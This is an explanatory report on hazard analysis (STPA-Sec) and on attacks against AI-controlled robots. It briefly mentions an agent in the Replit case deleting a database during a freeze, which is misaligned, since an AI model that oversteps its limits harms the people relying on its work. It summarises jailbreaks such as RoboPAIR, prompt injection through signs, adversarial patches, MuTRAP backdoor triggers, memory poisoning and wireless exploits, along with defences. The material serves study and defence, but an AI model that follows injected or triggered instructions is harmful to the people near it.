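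These scenarios come from reasoning about the plant, and nobody tested them by attacking it. There is some physical evidence that such attacks are possible. In an earlier laboratory experiment, MIT researchers changed the software of a motor's drive and made some of its components explode. *Protecting Chiller Systems from Cyberattack Using a Systems Thinking Approach* (2022), which applies the same method to industrial cooling, reports that a 300-ton chiller in a commercial building was destroyed in almost the way one of its scenarios describes.

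The cooling study also found an action channel that nobody was using. An outside company's energy management system recommended settings, and the plant's staff decided whether to adopt them. The system could also change the settings remotely, but the plant had left that feature switched off. If an AI agent took over recommending settings, an analyst who recorded only what the plant currently did would class it as an adviser, even though one configuration change could give it control of the machinery.

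### Why six agencies recommend STPA-Sec for agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommended STPA and STPA-Sec in May 2026 because security risks often come from how an agent's parts interact. They count people, hardware and safety filters among those parts. Monitoring is also difficult because agents produce long chains of reasoning and huge, repetitive logs, and it can be unclear at what point a decision was made.

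The agencies advise using STPA-Sec on both planned and working systems, and considering safety and security together. They give no worked example, so a team has to decide for itself what counts as a controller or a command in an agent.

The agencies recommend a related method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), for past incidents. The analyst starts from the event and looks for the controls that should have prevented it, at every level up to management. Researchers at MIT have used CAST on the theft of customer data from the retailer TJX, discovered in 2007, and on Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. In the Replit case, a CAST investigator would ask why the agent deleted the database, why only a written instruction enforced the freeze, and who could have changed that.

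### What researchers have found by applying STPA to AI

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed application to an agent's tool calls. It describes an agent that can list calendar events, change them and send email. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting, then reveals the nature of the appointment in its email to colleagues. There is no attacker, and each tool works correctly.

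Doshi and colleagues list everyone the agent affects, including the other meeting invitees, and what each of them values. They turn each value into a possible loss and work out what behaviour could cause it. They then require that emails leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and that the agent promptly tell all invitees about any change. The second requirement addresses a failure to act, which a search for leaks alone would not have found.

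They then translate the requirements into rules that software outside the model can enforce. One rule blocks any email containing data that its recipient is not allowed to see. Another requires each change to an event to be followed directly by one email to everyone invited. Some actions go ahead automatically, and the user has to confirm only the doubtful or serious ones, because people who get constant requests learn to approve them without reading.

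To check the design, Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of it in Alloy, a language whose software searches exhaustively for rule violations in sequences of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found a leak in the model without the rules. Once the rules were added, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. This result applies only to the model and assumes that every piece of data is labelled correctly, so a private appointment labelled "public" would still get through. They left enforcing the rules in a real agent for later work. They also go straight from losses to bad behaviour, without drawing a control diagram or checking the four kinds of unsafe control action, so their results support starting from losses more than the full method.

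Other researchers have analysed advanced AI systems more broadly. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found several unsafe control actions for each command it examined. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that AI systems can create a hazard together even when each operates exactly as trained. According to the same paper, errors of timing and duration are likely to be especially hard to deal with because AI can act much faster than its supervisors. If a guard takes ten seconds to cancel an unlock command, a burglar who needs only five can still get in.

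*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also covers correct commands that have no effect. For an agent, the worrying example would be a stop order that arrives too late or that the agent does not follow. A team that examined only the agent's own commands would miss this failure, because a person gives the stop order.

STPA is also harder to apply to machines that learn their behaviour. In ordinary equipment, each step of STPA refers to parts that an engineer designed, but a trained controller is a neural network with no written rule for an analyst to inspect. *RL-STPA* (2026) therefore reinterprets the steps for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The same difficulty would arise with a robot steered by a vision-language-action model.

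### Labour, judgement and likelihood

STPA takes a lot of work because a single command may need to be considered in many states. If a controller's decision depends on five variables with three possible values each, there are 3⁵ = 243 states to consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls methods of this type rigorous but labour-intensive. Leveson and Thomas say that in comparisons STPA has cost much less than older methods and found every scenario they found, plus others. However, they are promoting their own method, and their handbook gives no figures for these comparisons. They advise starting with a rough diagram before the design is settled and adding detail only where it matters.

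Language models can do some of this work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses them to help produce the long lists and keep each entry linked to a hazard. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at working through a checklist of unsafe control actions, with people reviewing the results.

But a model that leaves out a hazard could make a dangerous machine look safe. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* therefore applies STPA to such a tool, treating the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as controllers. This produced 29 principles, 21 for the analysis the tool writes and eight for the software and people around it. Each is tied to the place in the code that enforces it.

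The results also depend on the analyst, who decides what to include in the diagram and which losses count. The checklist helps analysts examine the commands they have drawn, but it doesn't help them find commands they left out. An analyst who didn't know about the energy management system's remote feature would have had no reason to draw that arrow.

The most important practical objection to STPA is that it does not rank its findings by likelihood. The cooling study acknowledges this and proposes looking for a way to set priorities. It also suggests rewording hazards as threats, because security teams need to defend against the most credible threats first. This partly reverses Young and Leveson's move away from focusing on attackers.

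Leveson and Thomas answer that probabilities are often the wrong guide. Engineers can estimate how often a metal part will crack, but software and people don't fail at random in the same way. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated one dangerous failure in 10 million flight hours, yet two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. They recommend ranking findings by the resulting losses. This works when the losses differ, but it doesn't help a plant manager rank 40 scenarios that all end in a destroyed generator.

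A rough estimate of an accident's probability is sometimes enough to decide on a fix. The relay costs $6,000 and the generator $11 million, so if the relay is reliable and cheap to install, it pays for itself as long as the chance of this accident over the relay's lifetime is more than about one in 1,800. Decisions about expensive fixes are harder, and a team still needs some estimate of how likely an attack is.

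### STPA-Sec and STRIDE on the same ship

*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022) applies three methods to a model of a ship. One of them, STRIDE, is Microsoft's checklist of six threat types. The paper closely examines the ballast pump, which moves water in and out of tanks to keep the ship balanced. The wrong water level can damage or sink the ship.

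One study used STPA-Sec to identify 17 unsafe control actions for the single command "start pump", such as running the pump when nobody needs it or running it for too long. The study also derived limits, such as never starting the pump without a water level reading. This rule applies whether the reading is missing because of an attack or a broken cable.

Sahay and colleagues used STRIDE on three components, rating each of the six threats by impact and likelihood. They rated impersonation, altered data and denial of service as the most serious threats to the engine controller. The STRIDE analysis was more specific about the attacker's methods than the STPA-Sec analysis, which recorded that a hacker might have compromised the controller but not how. It also ranked the threats, although they call the ratings very subjective. They criticise STRIDE for leaving out safety risks, such as a worn-out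 pump.

The count of 17 overstates how much more STPA-Sec found. The list includes "compromised because of external hacker" twice, once for giving the command and once for failing to give it. In standard STPA, a hacker is a cause and belongs in the fourth step. The same team also did all the analyses, so what they learned from one could have influenced the next. They had no list of the ship's real flaws to check the results against.

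Sahay and colleagues recommend using the methods together, with the threats from STRIDE as possible causes in STPA-Sec. For the office building, the team would first establish that unlocking the side door at night is dangerous, then use STRIDE to look for ways a stranger could get it unlocked. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) combines the two approaches differently, basing the analysis on the movement of data, as STRIDE's users do, and applies this to a digital car key.

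Sahay and colleagues also say that the causes STPA-Sec considers for attacks neglect confidentiality. This is a fair concern for a team whose agent handles private data as well as machinery, but the team can address it in the first step by listing the exposure of private data as a loss. Leveson and Thomas include the loss of sensitive information among their examples of losses, and Doshi and colleagues started from such a loss when they found the calendar agent's leak.

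## What have experiments shown about attacks on the AI models that steer robots?

Researchers have got AI-controlled robots to carry out requests they should refuse, made a robot arm fail at simple tasks by putting a printed picture in view, and planted hidden trigger words that add harmful steps to a household plan. They have also made robots drop, crush and knock over objects by misleading their sense of touch, without attacking an AI model. The experiments differ widely in what the attacker needed and whether anything physically moved.

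### Planners and vision-language-action models

In many robots, a language model acts as a planner. It reads an instruction and a description of the surroundings, then writes a plan using commands the robot already has, such as picking up an apple or walking forward. A conventional controller turns each command into motor movements. The plan is text, so other software can check it before the robot moves.

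A vision-language-action model can steer a robot without a written plan. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes the parts of one such model, OpenVLA. A vision encoder turns the camera image into numbers, a projector converts them into a form that a language model can process along with the instruction, and an action head turns the language model's output into a movement. After the robot moves, the camera takes another picture and the model computes the next movement.

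In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trace the path from input to physical effect roughly as follows:

instruction, memory and sensor readings → picture of the world → reasoning → plan → action → physical result

The result changes what the sensors pick up next, and the loop starts again. In a vision-language-action model, the three middle steps may happen inside the network, where a checker can't read them. In either design, an attacker who can influence an early step doesn't need access to the motors.

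| Attacker's way in | Effect on a planner | Effect on a vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken or typed instruction | Harmful steps in the plan | Harmful movements |
| Text or pictures in the scene | A changed plan, if the planner processes images | Changed movements, with no plan to inspect |
| Training or tuning data | A trigger that adds harmful steps | A trigger that changes movements |
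| Touch sensor | A sound plan that the controller carries out badly | Wrong movements, if the model or a controller below it uses the reading |

Practical robots often mix the two designs. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes robots in which one model interprets images, another divides the task into steps, and a vision-language-action model or a conventional controller produces the movements. A threat model for such a robot needs to cover both columns of the table.

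### Requests a robot should refuse

AI companies train language models to refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested whether that training protects robots. Their program, RoboPAIR, uses a language model to rewrite a harmful request repeatedly until the robot's model complies. It adapts PAIR, an earlier program for attacking chatbots, and adds a check that the robot could carry out the reply.

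They attacked three systems with different levels of access:

- **Dolphins** is a self-driving model from Nvidia. The attacker had full access to it. The model wrote driving plans for seven short video clips, and no vehicle was involved.
- **Jackal** is a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, which the researchers ran with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. The attacker knew the planner's instructions and the system's design, but could not alter the controllers.
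- **Go2** is a four-legged robot that Unitree sells commercially, with GPT-3.5 behind its voice assistant. The attacker could only speak to it.

Each system was tested on seven harmful tasks, five times per task. For the two robots, these included colliding with a person, blocking an emergency exit and entering a forbidden area.

| Kind of request | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 5 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
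| PAIR, the chatbot attack | 9 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 17 of 35 |
| Request with fewer details about the situation | 35 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

PAIR did worse because it often got the model to talk about a harmful act or call commands the robot did not have. An attack on Dolphins counted as a success if it produced a dangerous written plan, whereas an attack on the Go2 counted only if the robot performed the action.

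As with the 720 failed attempts on Claude Code, 35 successes out of 35 leave some doubt about the true success rate. A rate of 92 per cent would still produce that result about one time in twenty. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests, because the 35 trials were seven tasks repeated five times.

The Go2 attack also took more preparation than "voice only" suggests. Robey and colleagues first got the robot to reveal its hidden instructions, then used these to develop their requests on a computer before reading them aloud. They also found that the voice assistant could switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance, after which the robot would walk into whatever was in its path. The obvious fix is to prevent the language model from controlling that setting.

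GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models, so the attack success rates against them are weak evidence about a robot on sale today. The third row of the table is more relevant. It shows that leaving out details of the situation worked nearly as well as an automated attack, and a more persuasive attack program adds little if the robot already complies.

BadRobot, a 2024 attack, targeted robots' language models through spoken conversation, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) describes POEX, also from 2024, which searches for inputs that produce plans a robot can physically carry out. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026) introduces Blindfold, the most recent of these attacks. It exploits language models' limited ability to predict the physical consequences of actions by giving the robot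 instructions that look harmless but are dangerous in combination. Liu, Guo and colleagues report that both BadRobot and Blindfold were tested in simulation and on real robots.

### Why refusing harmful text is not enough

A chatbot's instructions for building a bomb are harmful whoever is in the room, but a command to a robot can be safe or dangerous depending on the scene. Robey and colleagues give the example of a command to walk forward, which is harmless in an empty room and harmful if someone is standing in the way. Control-based safety analysis would class the harmful case as an unsafe control action of the "given when harmful" kind. A filter that reads only the command can't detect the danger, because it depends on information that isn't in the text.

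They conclude that robots run by language models are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs". That claim is broad for a study of three systems, and the people making the requests in these trials did intend harm. But their narrower point, that a robot's safeguards need to take account of its surroundings, holds for any robot.

A sequence of individually harmless steps can also be dangerous. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that pours bleach into a cup, puts the cup on a table and later serves coffee in it. If a dozen ordinary chores come in between, a safeguard that no longer has a record of the bleach will not flag serving the coffee as dangerous.

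A robot can also refuse a request in words and still carry it out. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* lists this mismatch between what a model says and what the robot does among the weaknesses that BadRobot exploited. A robot's model may produce both a reply for the user and a command for the controller. If safety training has mostly shaped the reply, the model can refuse in its reply while still sending the command. Anyone who tests such a robot by reading only its replies will wrongly conclude that the safeguard worked.

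Liu, Chen and colleagues extend the argument to written plans. A plan can make sense as text and still lead to an unsafe movement, because the danger also depends on the robot's position, the lighting and the layout of objects. Checking the plan's wording is therefore useful but can miss unsafe movements.

Liu, Guo and colleagues want researchers to report how often an attack produces a harmful plan separately from how often the harm occurs, much as Baek and colleagues recommend for software agents. If few harmful plans succeed, a safety stop may have worked, or the robot may have lacked the skill to carry them out.

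### Misleading text and pictures in the scene

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) points out that a robot's prompt now includes what the robot sees and hears, as well as text. An attacker can therefore try to influence the robot by leaving something in front of its camera.

Liu, Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways that visual input can mislead an AI model that steers a robot. The model may read a printed sign correctly but wrongly treat it as an order, or a picture with no readable message may distort how the model perceives the scene. To handle the sign, the model needs some way to determine whose instructions to follow. Better vision won't help, because the model has already read the sign correctly.

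*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studies indirect prompt injection through signs in the workspace of robots whose planners process images. Its benchmark contains 20 attack texts in four categories, and it tests three defences: a warning in the planner's instructions, a second stage of verification, and software that masks text in the image before the planner receives it. All three substantially reduced the attacks' success, but the size of the reduction depended on the model. Masking text would hinder a robot that needs to read, such as an arm that sorts parcels by their labels.

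Most work on distorted perception uses an adversarial patch, a picture that an attacker computes in advance to disrupt a model. The clearest physical test is in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026). The researchers ran OpenVLA on a real industrial arm with an overhead camera and placed a printed patch in the workspace, roughly facing the camera. They ran each of two manipulation tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it.

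| Task | Success without the patch | Success with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72 per cent (36 of 50) | 12 per cent (6 of 50) |
| B | 58 per cent (29 of 50) | 8 per cent (4 of 50) |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The patch eliminated more than four-fifths of the successes in each task, and the paper reports that simple defences alone could not suppress the attack. But even without an attack, the arm failed at 28 per cent of attempts at task A and 42 per cent at task B, so a factory would be unlikely to rely on it. The result also measures disruption, meaning that the arm handled objects incorrectly and didn't finish its tasks, not that it made movements the attacker chose.

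*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) pursues that harder goal with a patch that looks like an ordinary picture and is meant to steer the robot towards a particular action whenever the patch is visible. The attacker cannot change the model, the instruction or the robot's state. The paper considers two levels of access. An attacker with full access can compute how each change to the picture affects the model, while one with less access can only submit images and instructions and observe the movements the model predicts.

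*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) tests a single patch on five robot models and four sets of tasks, and reports that it also worked on models the attacker could not inspect. The attacker chooses which object the robot will mishandle by choosing where to place the patch. If patches prove to transfer reliably between models on real robots, keeping a robot's model secret will give little protection, because an attacker can develop the patch on a similar public model.

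Some attacks aim to stop the robot. Liu, Guo and colleagues list FreezeVLA, which was tested in simulation and uses images to make a vision-language-action model stop acting. They also list an attack, tested on a real robot, that halts the robot by abusing its safety responses. A frozen robot is often safe, but not if someone depends on it to let go or to move out of a doorway.

### Hidden triggers from training

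A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that a particular input later activates. In *MuTRAP* (2025), which a robotics conference accepted for 2026, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University planted backdoors in robot planners.

The attack applies to a common setup in which one large language model runs on a central server and each robot has a small set of extra numbers that adapt the model to its job, such as working in a kitchen. The attacker cannot alter the central model or the robot's hardware, but must either supply the data for tuning those extra numbers or have access to the tuning itself. Someone must later insert a trigger word into the task description. A company that buys its tuning from an outside supplier should therefore treat the supplier as a trust boundary, even if the main model comes from a company it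 trusts.

The researchers tested seven language models, with two trigger words for each. When a trigger was present, the planners produced the harmful steps in 97.3 to 100 per cent of cases. Without a trigger, 99.4 to 100 per cent of outputs did not contain those steps. The newest models tested were openly available and, at about eight billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems.

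An attacker might want a backdoor to have many triggers, so that no single odd word keeps appearing. With 10 or 20 triggers chosen as in earlier attacks, the backdoor became unreliable and conspicuous, and unrelated words set it off up to 71.6 per cent of the time. With Al Nahian and colleagues' selection method, unrelated words set it off at most 2.5 per cent of the time, and even the least effective trigger worked at least 97.5 per cent of the time.

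Ordinary acceptance tests would probably miss such a backdoor, because the robot would still do its chores when the trigger was absent. The researchers ran plans for six household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator, without any trigger. For all five models tested this way, average success was slightly higher after the attack than before, for instance 70.7 against 68.8 per cent for Llama-2-7B. These small gains mean little, because results for single tasks moved a good deal in both directions.

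The success rates of nearly 100 per cent are for written plans. Al Nahian and colleagues also showed that a real robot, an arm on a wheeled base, can carry out such a plan. They used a toy knife and a toy hand for this demonstration and report no success rate for it.

### PROTEA, a judge for plans

PROTEA, a defence from an overlapping group of researchers, uses a separate language model to judge whether a plan is malicious before the robot carries it out. Altaweel and colleagues compared three versions. In the simplest, the judge receives the whole plan and a full description of the surroundings. Another version removes objects from the description if the plan does not involve them. The complete PROTEA also goes through the plan one step at a time and records how each step has changed the relevant objects, so it can track the bleach in the cup.

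The researchers started from 750 harmless household plans and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them, such as putting metal in a microwave or throwing away a phone. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They used the VirtualHome simulator to check that the resulting plans could run.

With the simplest version, at least 90 per cent of each judge model's alarms were correct (its precision), but the share of harmful plans caught (recall) ranged across the six models from 50.7 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 95.5 per cent for xAI's Grok-3-mini. Removing irrelevant objects raised the weaker models' recall by up to about 30 per cent on the harder plans. Checking step by step helped them most, but it mainly added false alarms for the three models that already did well.

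| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, step by step | Recall, whole plan | Recall, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

Assessing each step alone made these judges too quick to flag harmless actions. They objected when a robot approached a bin or threw out clean towels, which is wasteful but harms nobody. A more elaborate defence is therefore not always better, and a team would have to test it with the judge it intends to use.

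Even the good precision figures would fall sharply in a real home, where harmful plans are rare. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful, and a judge catches 95 per cent of harmful plans but wrongly stops 5 per cent of harmless ones. For every 1,000 plans, it would raise about one correct alarm and 50 false ones. Only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct, so people would soon learn to dismiss them.

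Altaweel and colleagues tested PROTEA on plans into which they had inserted harmful steps themselves, not on plans produced by a backdoor attack such as MuTRAP. PROTEA also assumes that the judge is trustworthy and that its description of the room is accurate. An attacker who can distort the robot's sensor readings could make that description inaccurate. The judge would also have no plan to check if the robot used a vision-language-action model that doesn't write one.

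### False touch signals

The most thorough physical experiment in this area, *PhantomTac* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), attacked touch sensors rather than an AI model. It misled the magnetic sensors that some robots use to judge how hard they are gripping. The attacker hides a thin magnetic tag under an ordinary-looking label on an object and leaves. When the robot touches the object, the sensor gives a wrong force reading.

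These sensors contain a small magnet in a soft layer. Pressure moves the magnet, and detectors underneath measure the change in its magnetic field, which is converted into a force reading. Some sensors reduce interference from other magnetic fields by subtracting one detector's reading from its neighbour's, which removes any field that is about the same at both. This works for distant sources because a magnetic field weakens roughly with the cube of distance. If two detectors are 2 millimetres apart, the field from a source 100 millimetres from the nearer detector is about 6 per cent stronger there than at the other. If the source is 5 millimetres away, its field is about 2.7 times as strong at the nearer detector, and subtraction leaves a large false signal.

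Zhang and colleagues tried this on two robots, both running conventional feedback controllers along fixed paths. A small arm had to pick up a paper box, tightening its grip when the measured force was too low and loosening it when the force was too high. When the tag made the force seem higher than it was, the arm stopped closing too early and dropped the box; when the tag made it seem lower, the arm kept squeezing and damaged the box. A Unitree G1 humanoid had to reach towards a vase and stop on contact. Under attack, it either withdrew before touching the vase or pushed it over. As with the thermostat next to the hot lamp, every component followed its rule but the input was false.

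Without a tag, each robot succeeded in all 20 of its trials. The researchers then measured how precisely the arm had to meet the tag for the attack to work, using the version that makes the arm drop the box. They shifted the grip in four directions, one millimetre at a time, and ran 20 trials at each position. The attack worked more than 95 per cent of the time when the grip was within 8 millimetres of the intended spot, and less often beyond that. This figure applies only to the arm, as the humanoid's results are demonstrations.

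The attacker needs brief access to the object but not to the robot, and this is easy to arrange when the object is a parcel. They also have to know which sensor model the robot uses and study another sensor of that model. A small magnet disturbed all four sensor models tested, from two manufacturers, but a tag that produces a chosen false force has to be matched to the particular model. Optical and electrical touch sensors are not vulnerable to this attack.

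Zhang and colleagues propose checking the touch reading against other signals, but they have not tested this defence. For example, if the sensor shows a firm grip but the gripper's motor is drawing no extra current, something is wrong. This check resembles the independent voltage reading that would have helped the power plant's operator.

### How far simulated results carry over

| Experiment | What the attacker needed | What counted as success | What moved |
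|---|---|---|---|
| RoboPAIR on Dolphins | Full access to the model | A dangerous driving plan | Nothing |
| RoboPAIR on Jackal | Knowledge of the planner's instructions and design | The robot carried out the request | A real wheeled robot |
| RoboPAIR on Go2 | Voice commands, prepared with the robot's hidden instructions | The robot carried out the request | A real four-legged robot |
| Printed patch on OpenVLA | A picture made in advance, in view of the camera | The robot failed at its task | A real arm |
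| MuTRAP | Influence over tuning, then a trigger word in the task | Harmful steps in a written plan | Simulated plans; a real arm in a demonstration |
| PhantomTac | Brief access to an object, and a matching sensor to study | The arm dropped the box | A real arm, and a humanoid in demonstrations |

Most attack studies rely at least partly on simulation. Liu, Guo and colleagues list 58 of them up to mid-August 2026, including 30 from that year. Their table names a real robot for about 16, while at least 22 used only simulators. These labels are rough. For example, the table lists the patch experiment with 200 trials on a real arm under "physical tests".

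Liu, Guo and colleagues note that simulators often idealise vision, movement, communication delays and safety stops. Attack success rates measured in simulation could therefore be too high or too low, so a fixed discount cannot correct them. A patch that works in clean simulated light may fail in glare or at an angle, and a real safety stop may halt a movement that the simulator would have completed. But an attack could also succeed more often on a real machine, where small errors can accumulate because each wrong movement changes the next camera image.

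They recommend testing first in simulators, then on real sensors and then on complete robots, with low speeds, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. They also warn that the number of studies of an attack doesn't measure its risk. Half of the 58 studies involve cameras and other sensors, partly because such attacks are easy to measure. Only two involve a robot's memory or the reference material it retrieves, although a false note in memory could affect every later task.

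## How exposed are robots through their wireless, cloud and network interfaces?

An attacker can often control a robot without influencing its AI model. Motors carry out whatever commands reach them, and many robots also accept commands over Bluetooth, over Wi-Fi or from the manufacturer's servers. Robey and colleagues had to persuade the voice assistant on Unitree's four-legged Go2 before they could misuse the robot. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two flaws in the same robot that let an attacker bypass the assistant, so training it to refuse harmful requests would not have helped.

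### Five routes to the motors

An attacker's most direct route into a robot is local wireless, usually Bluetooth or a Wi-Fi network that the robot provides. Owners need this connection to set the robot up before it has internet access, and some manufacturers let the robot accept any device that connects. The attacker has to be nearby, but doesn't have to touch the robot or know its owner.

The owner's phone app is another way in, because it contains whatever it needs to command the robot. Someone who reverse-engineers or modifies the app may be able to command the robot too. One of the two Go2 flaws involved data that the app stores on the phone.

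Many robots also stay connected to the manufacturer's cloud service, which relays the owner's commands. An attacker can use this route from anywhere. If the service does not check which account owns which robot, a single login may give access to all of them.

The update service can replace the robot's software, so anyone who impersonates the service may gain lasting control. In 2025, CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* warned that attackers could send malicious updates to seven models or series of robot vacuum, partly because the machines didn't check that the software they downloaded was genuine. Later software versions fix this.

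The last route is the messages that a robot's own components send one another. Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free collection of software that runs on top of an operating system such as Linux. ROS divides a robot's software into small programs called nodes, which exchange messages on named topics. For example, a camera node might publish pictures, a navigation node might use them to publish a speed and direction, and a motor node might turn the wheels accordingly.

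In the original ROS, the motor node could not check who had sent a command. Its successor, ROS 2, offers encryption and identity checks, but developers have to switch them on. Missing checks do little harm while the messages stay inside the robot, but GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020) records that transport robots made by MiR exposed their ROS messages on every network interface, including poorly secured Wi-Fi. The other Go2 flaw also involved messages between components.

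### Four disclosures from 2026

| Robot | Route | Precondition | Possible effect | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 EDU, a humanoid | Bluetooth, with help from Unitree's cloud service | Being within range, with any Unitree account | Control of the computer that runs movement, cameras and speakers | Cloud service fixed in July; a September update reportedly fixes the robot |
| Shark vacuums | Cloud service | A digital certificate from another Shark vacuum in the same server region | Control of other people's vacuums and, on some models, access to the camera | Fixed in the cloud on 20 July |
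| Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot | The robot's own Wi-Fi | A connection to that network | Control of movement, cameras, sensors and emergency stop | None reported |
| Energize Lab's Eiliko toys | Cloud service | The toy is online | Private conversations exposed; the toy's memory and speech altered | Energize Lab would not answer questions |

The G1 flaw combined two weaknesses. The robot accepted the first setup messages over Bluetooth from anyone nearby, but later steps needed a secret key specific to that robot. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Unitree's cloud service gave the key to anyone with a valid account, without checking that they owned the robot. A separate flaw gave attackers on the same network another way to control the movement computer.

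The official entry, *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) from Spain's national cyber security agency, INCIBE, describes an attacker who needs no credentials. That no longer applies to most attackers, who have needed an account linked to the target robot or a previously obtained key since Unitree added the ownership check in July. The check runs on a server and cannot revoke keys the server has already issued, so the robot's own software also needed fixing. Laflamme says Unitree fixed it in an update on 1 September, though Laflamme had not tested the update, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

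In the Shark case, the cloud service correctly identified each vacuum by its certificate but gave the certificate's holder far too many permissions. A researcher known as tokay0 took a certificate from one vacuum and used it to control another. In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State calls this a failure of authorisation rather than authentication. In STRIDE, this is elevation of privilege, and stronger authentication would not have prevented it.

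tokay0 owned both vacuums in the test. Over 24 hours, the researcher also observed more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one server region, and about 674,000 gave a reply associated with the command feature. These figures indicate how many machines an attacker might have reached, but nobody is known to have hacked them.

SharkNinja, the manufacturer, acknowledged the report in March but had not fixed the flaw when tokay0 published it on 13 July, according to CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026). The fix came a week later, and SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed" the problem (*Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*). Publicity probably sped up the fix, although the company may already have been working on it.

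Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60 robot. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes three flaws involving version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. The first lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it without logging in. The second lets someone with a modified app join a session unnoticed, and the third lets an attacker disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

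That last flaw matters for safety because the emergency stop is sent over the network. If an attacker cuts off the operator, the operator may be unable to stop the robot from the app. In control-based safety analysis, this is the unsafe control action "not given when needed". People who work near the robot need a stop that does not depend on the same network. When INCIBE published the advisory on 27 July, it listed no known attacks and no solution. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in December that the advisory still listed no fix.

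The Eiliko case involves speech rather than movement. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), citing an investigation by The Verge, reports that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko. More than 31,000 user profiles belonged to children. Azdoufal also changed the memory of a reporter's toy, which then called the reporter Martha and said the reporter's parents had died in a car crash.

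Azdoufal did this through Energize Lab's online service, so it was memory poisoning without prompt injection. Some safeguards still worked, such as the toy's warning against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. Nobody showed that an attacker could control its motors. But a toy that a child trusts could cause physical harm by telling the child to do something dangerous, so a threat model should treat its loudspeaker as an action channel.

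### Can an attack spread from robot to robot?

Robots that accept wireless commands can also send them, so a hacked robot could attack its neighbours. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported such a flaw in 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) records that it affected at least four Unitree models, the Go2, G1, H1 and B2, because they shared software. The researchers published the flaw after Unitree stopped responding to them, and the company later said it had completed most of the fixes. Unitree handled the 2026 G1 report better. Laflamme praised its security team for responding quickly and received $6,700 in rewards.

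Laflamme also describes the G1 attack as able to spread, but tested this only on two robots in one room. Unitree's July change to its cloud service breaks the version of the attack used in that test. Whether such an attack would spread widely depends on two quantities:

R = n × p

Here n is the average number of vulnerable robots that come within range of an infected one before somebody repairs it, and p is the chance that the attack succeeds on each. The number of infected robots grows only if R is above 1. If a warehouse keeps 20 identical robots within range of one another and p is 0.5, the first infected robot would infect an average of about 9.5 of the other 19. A humanoid alone in a laboratory would infect none. A test with two robots shows that p is above zero but doesn't measure n, which depends on where people keep their robots.

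Robots in a fleet may also trust one another more than they trust outsiders. Security researcher Nick Aleks described in a talk how an infected drone could be used to attack other drones and the operator's control station (summarised in Laskov, 2026, *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station*). A fleet's threat model therefore needs a trust boundary around each robot, separating it even from the other robots and the controller.

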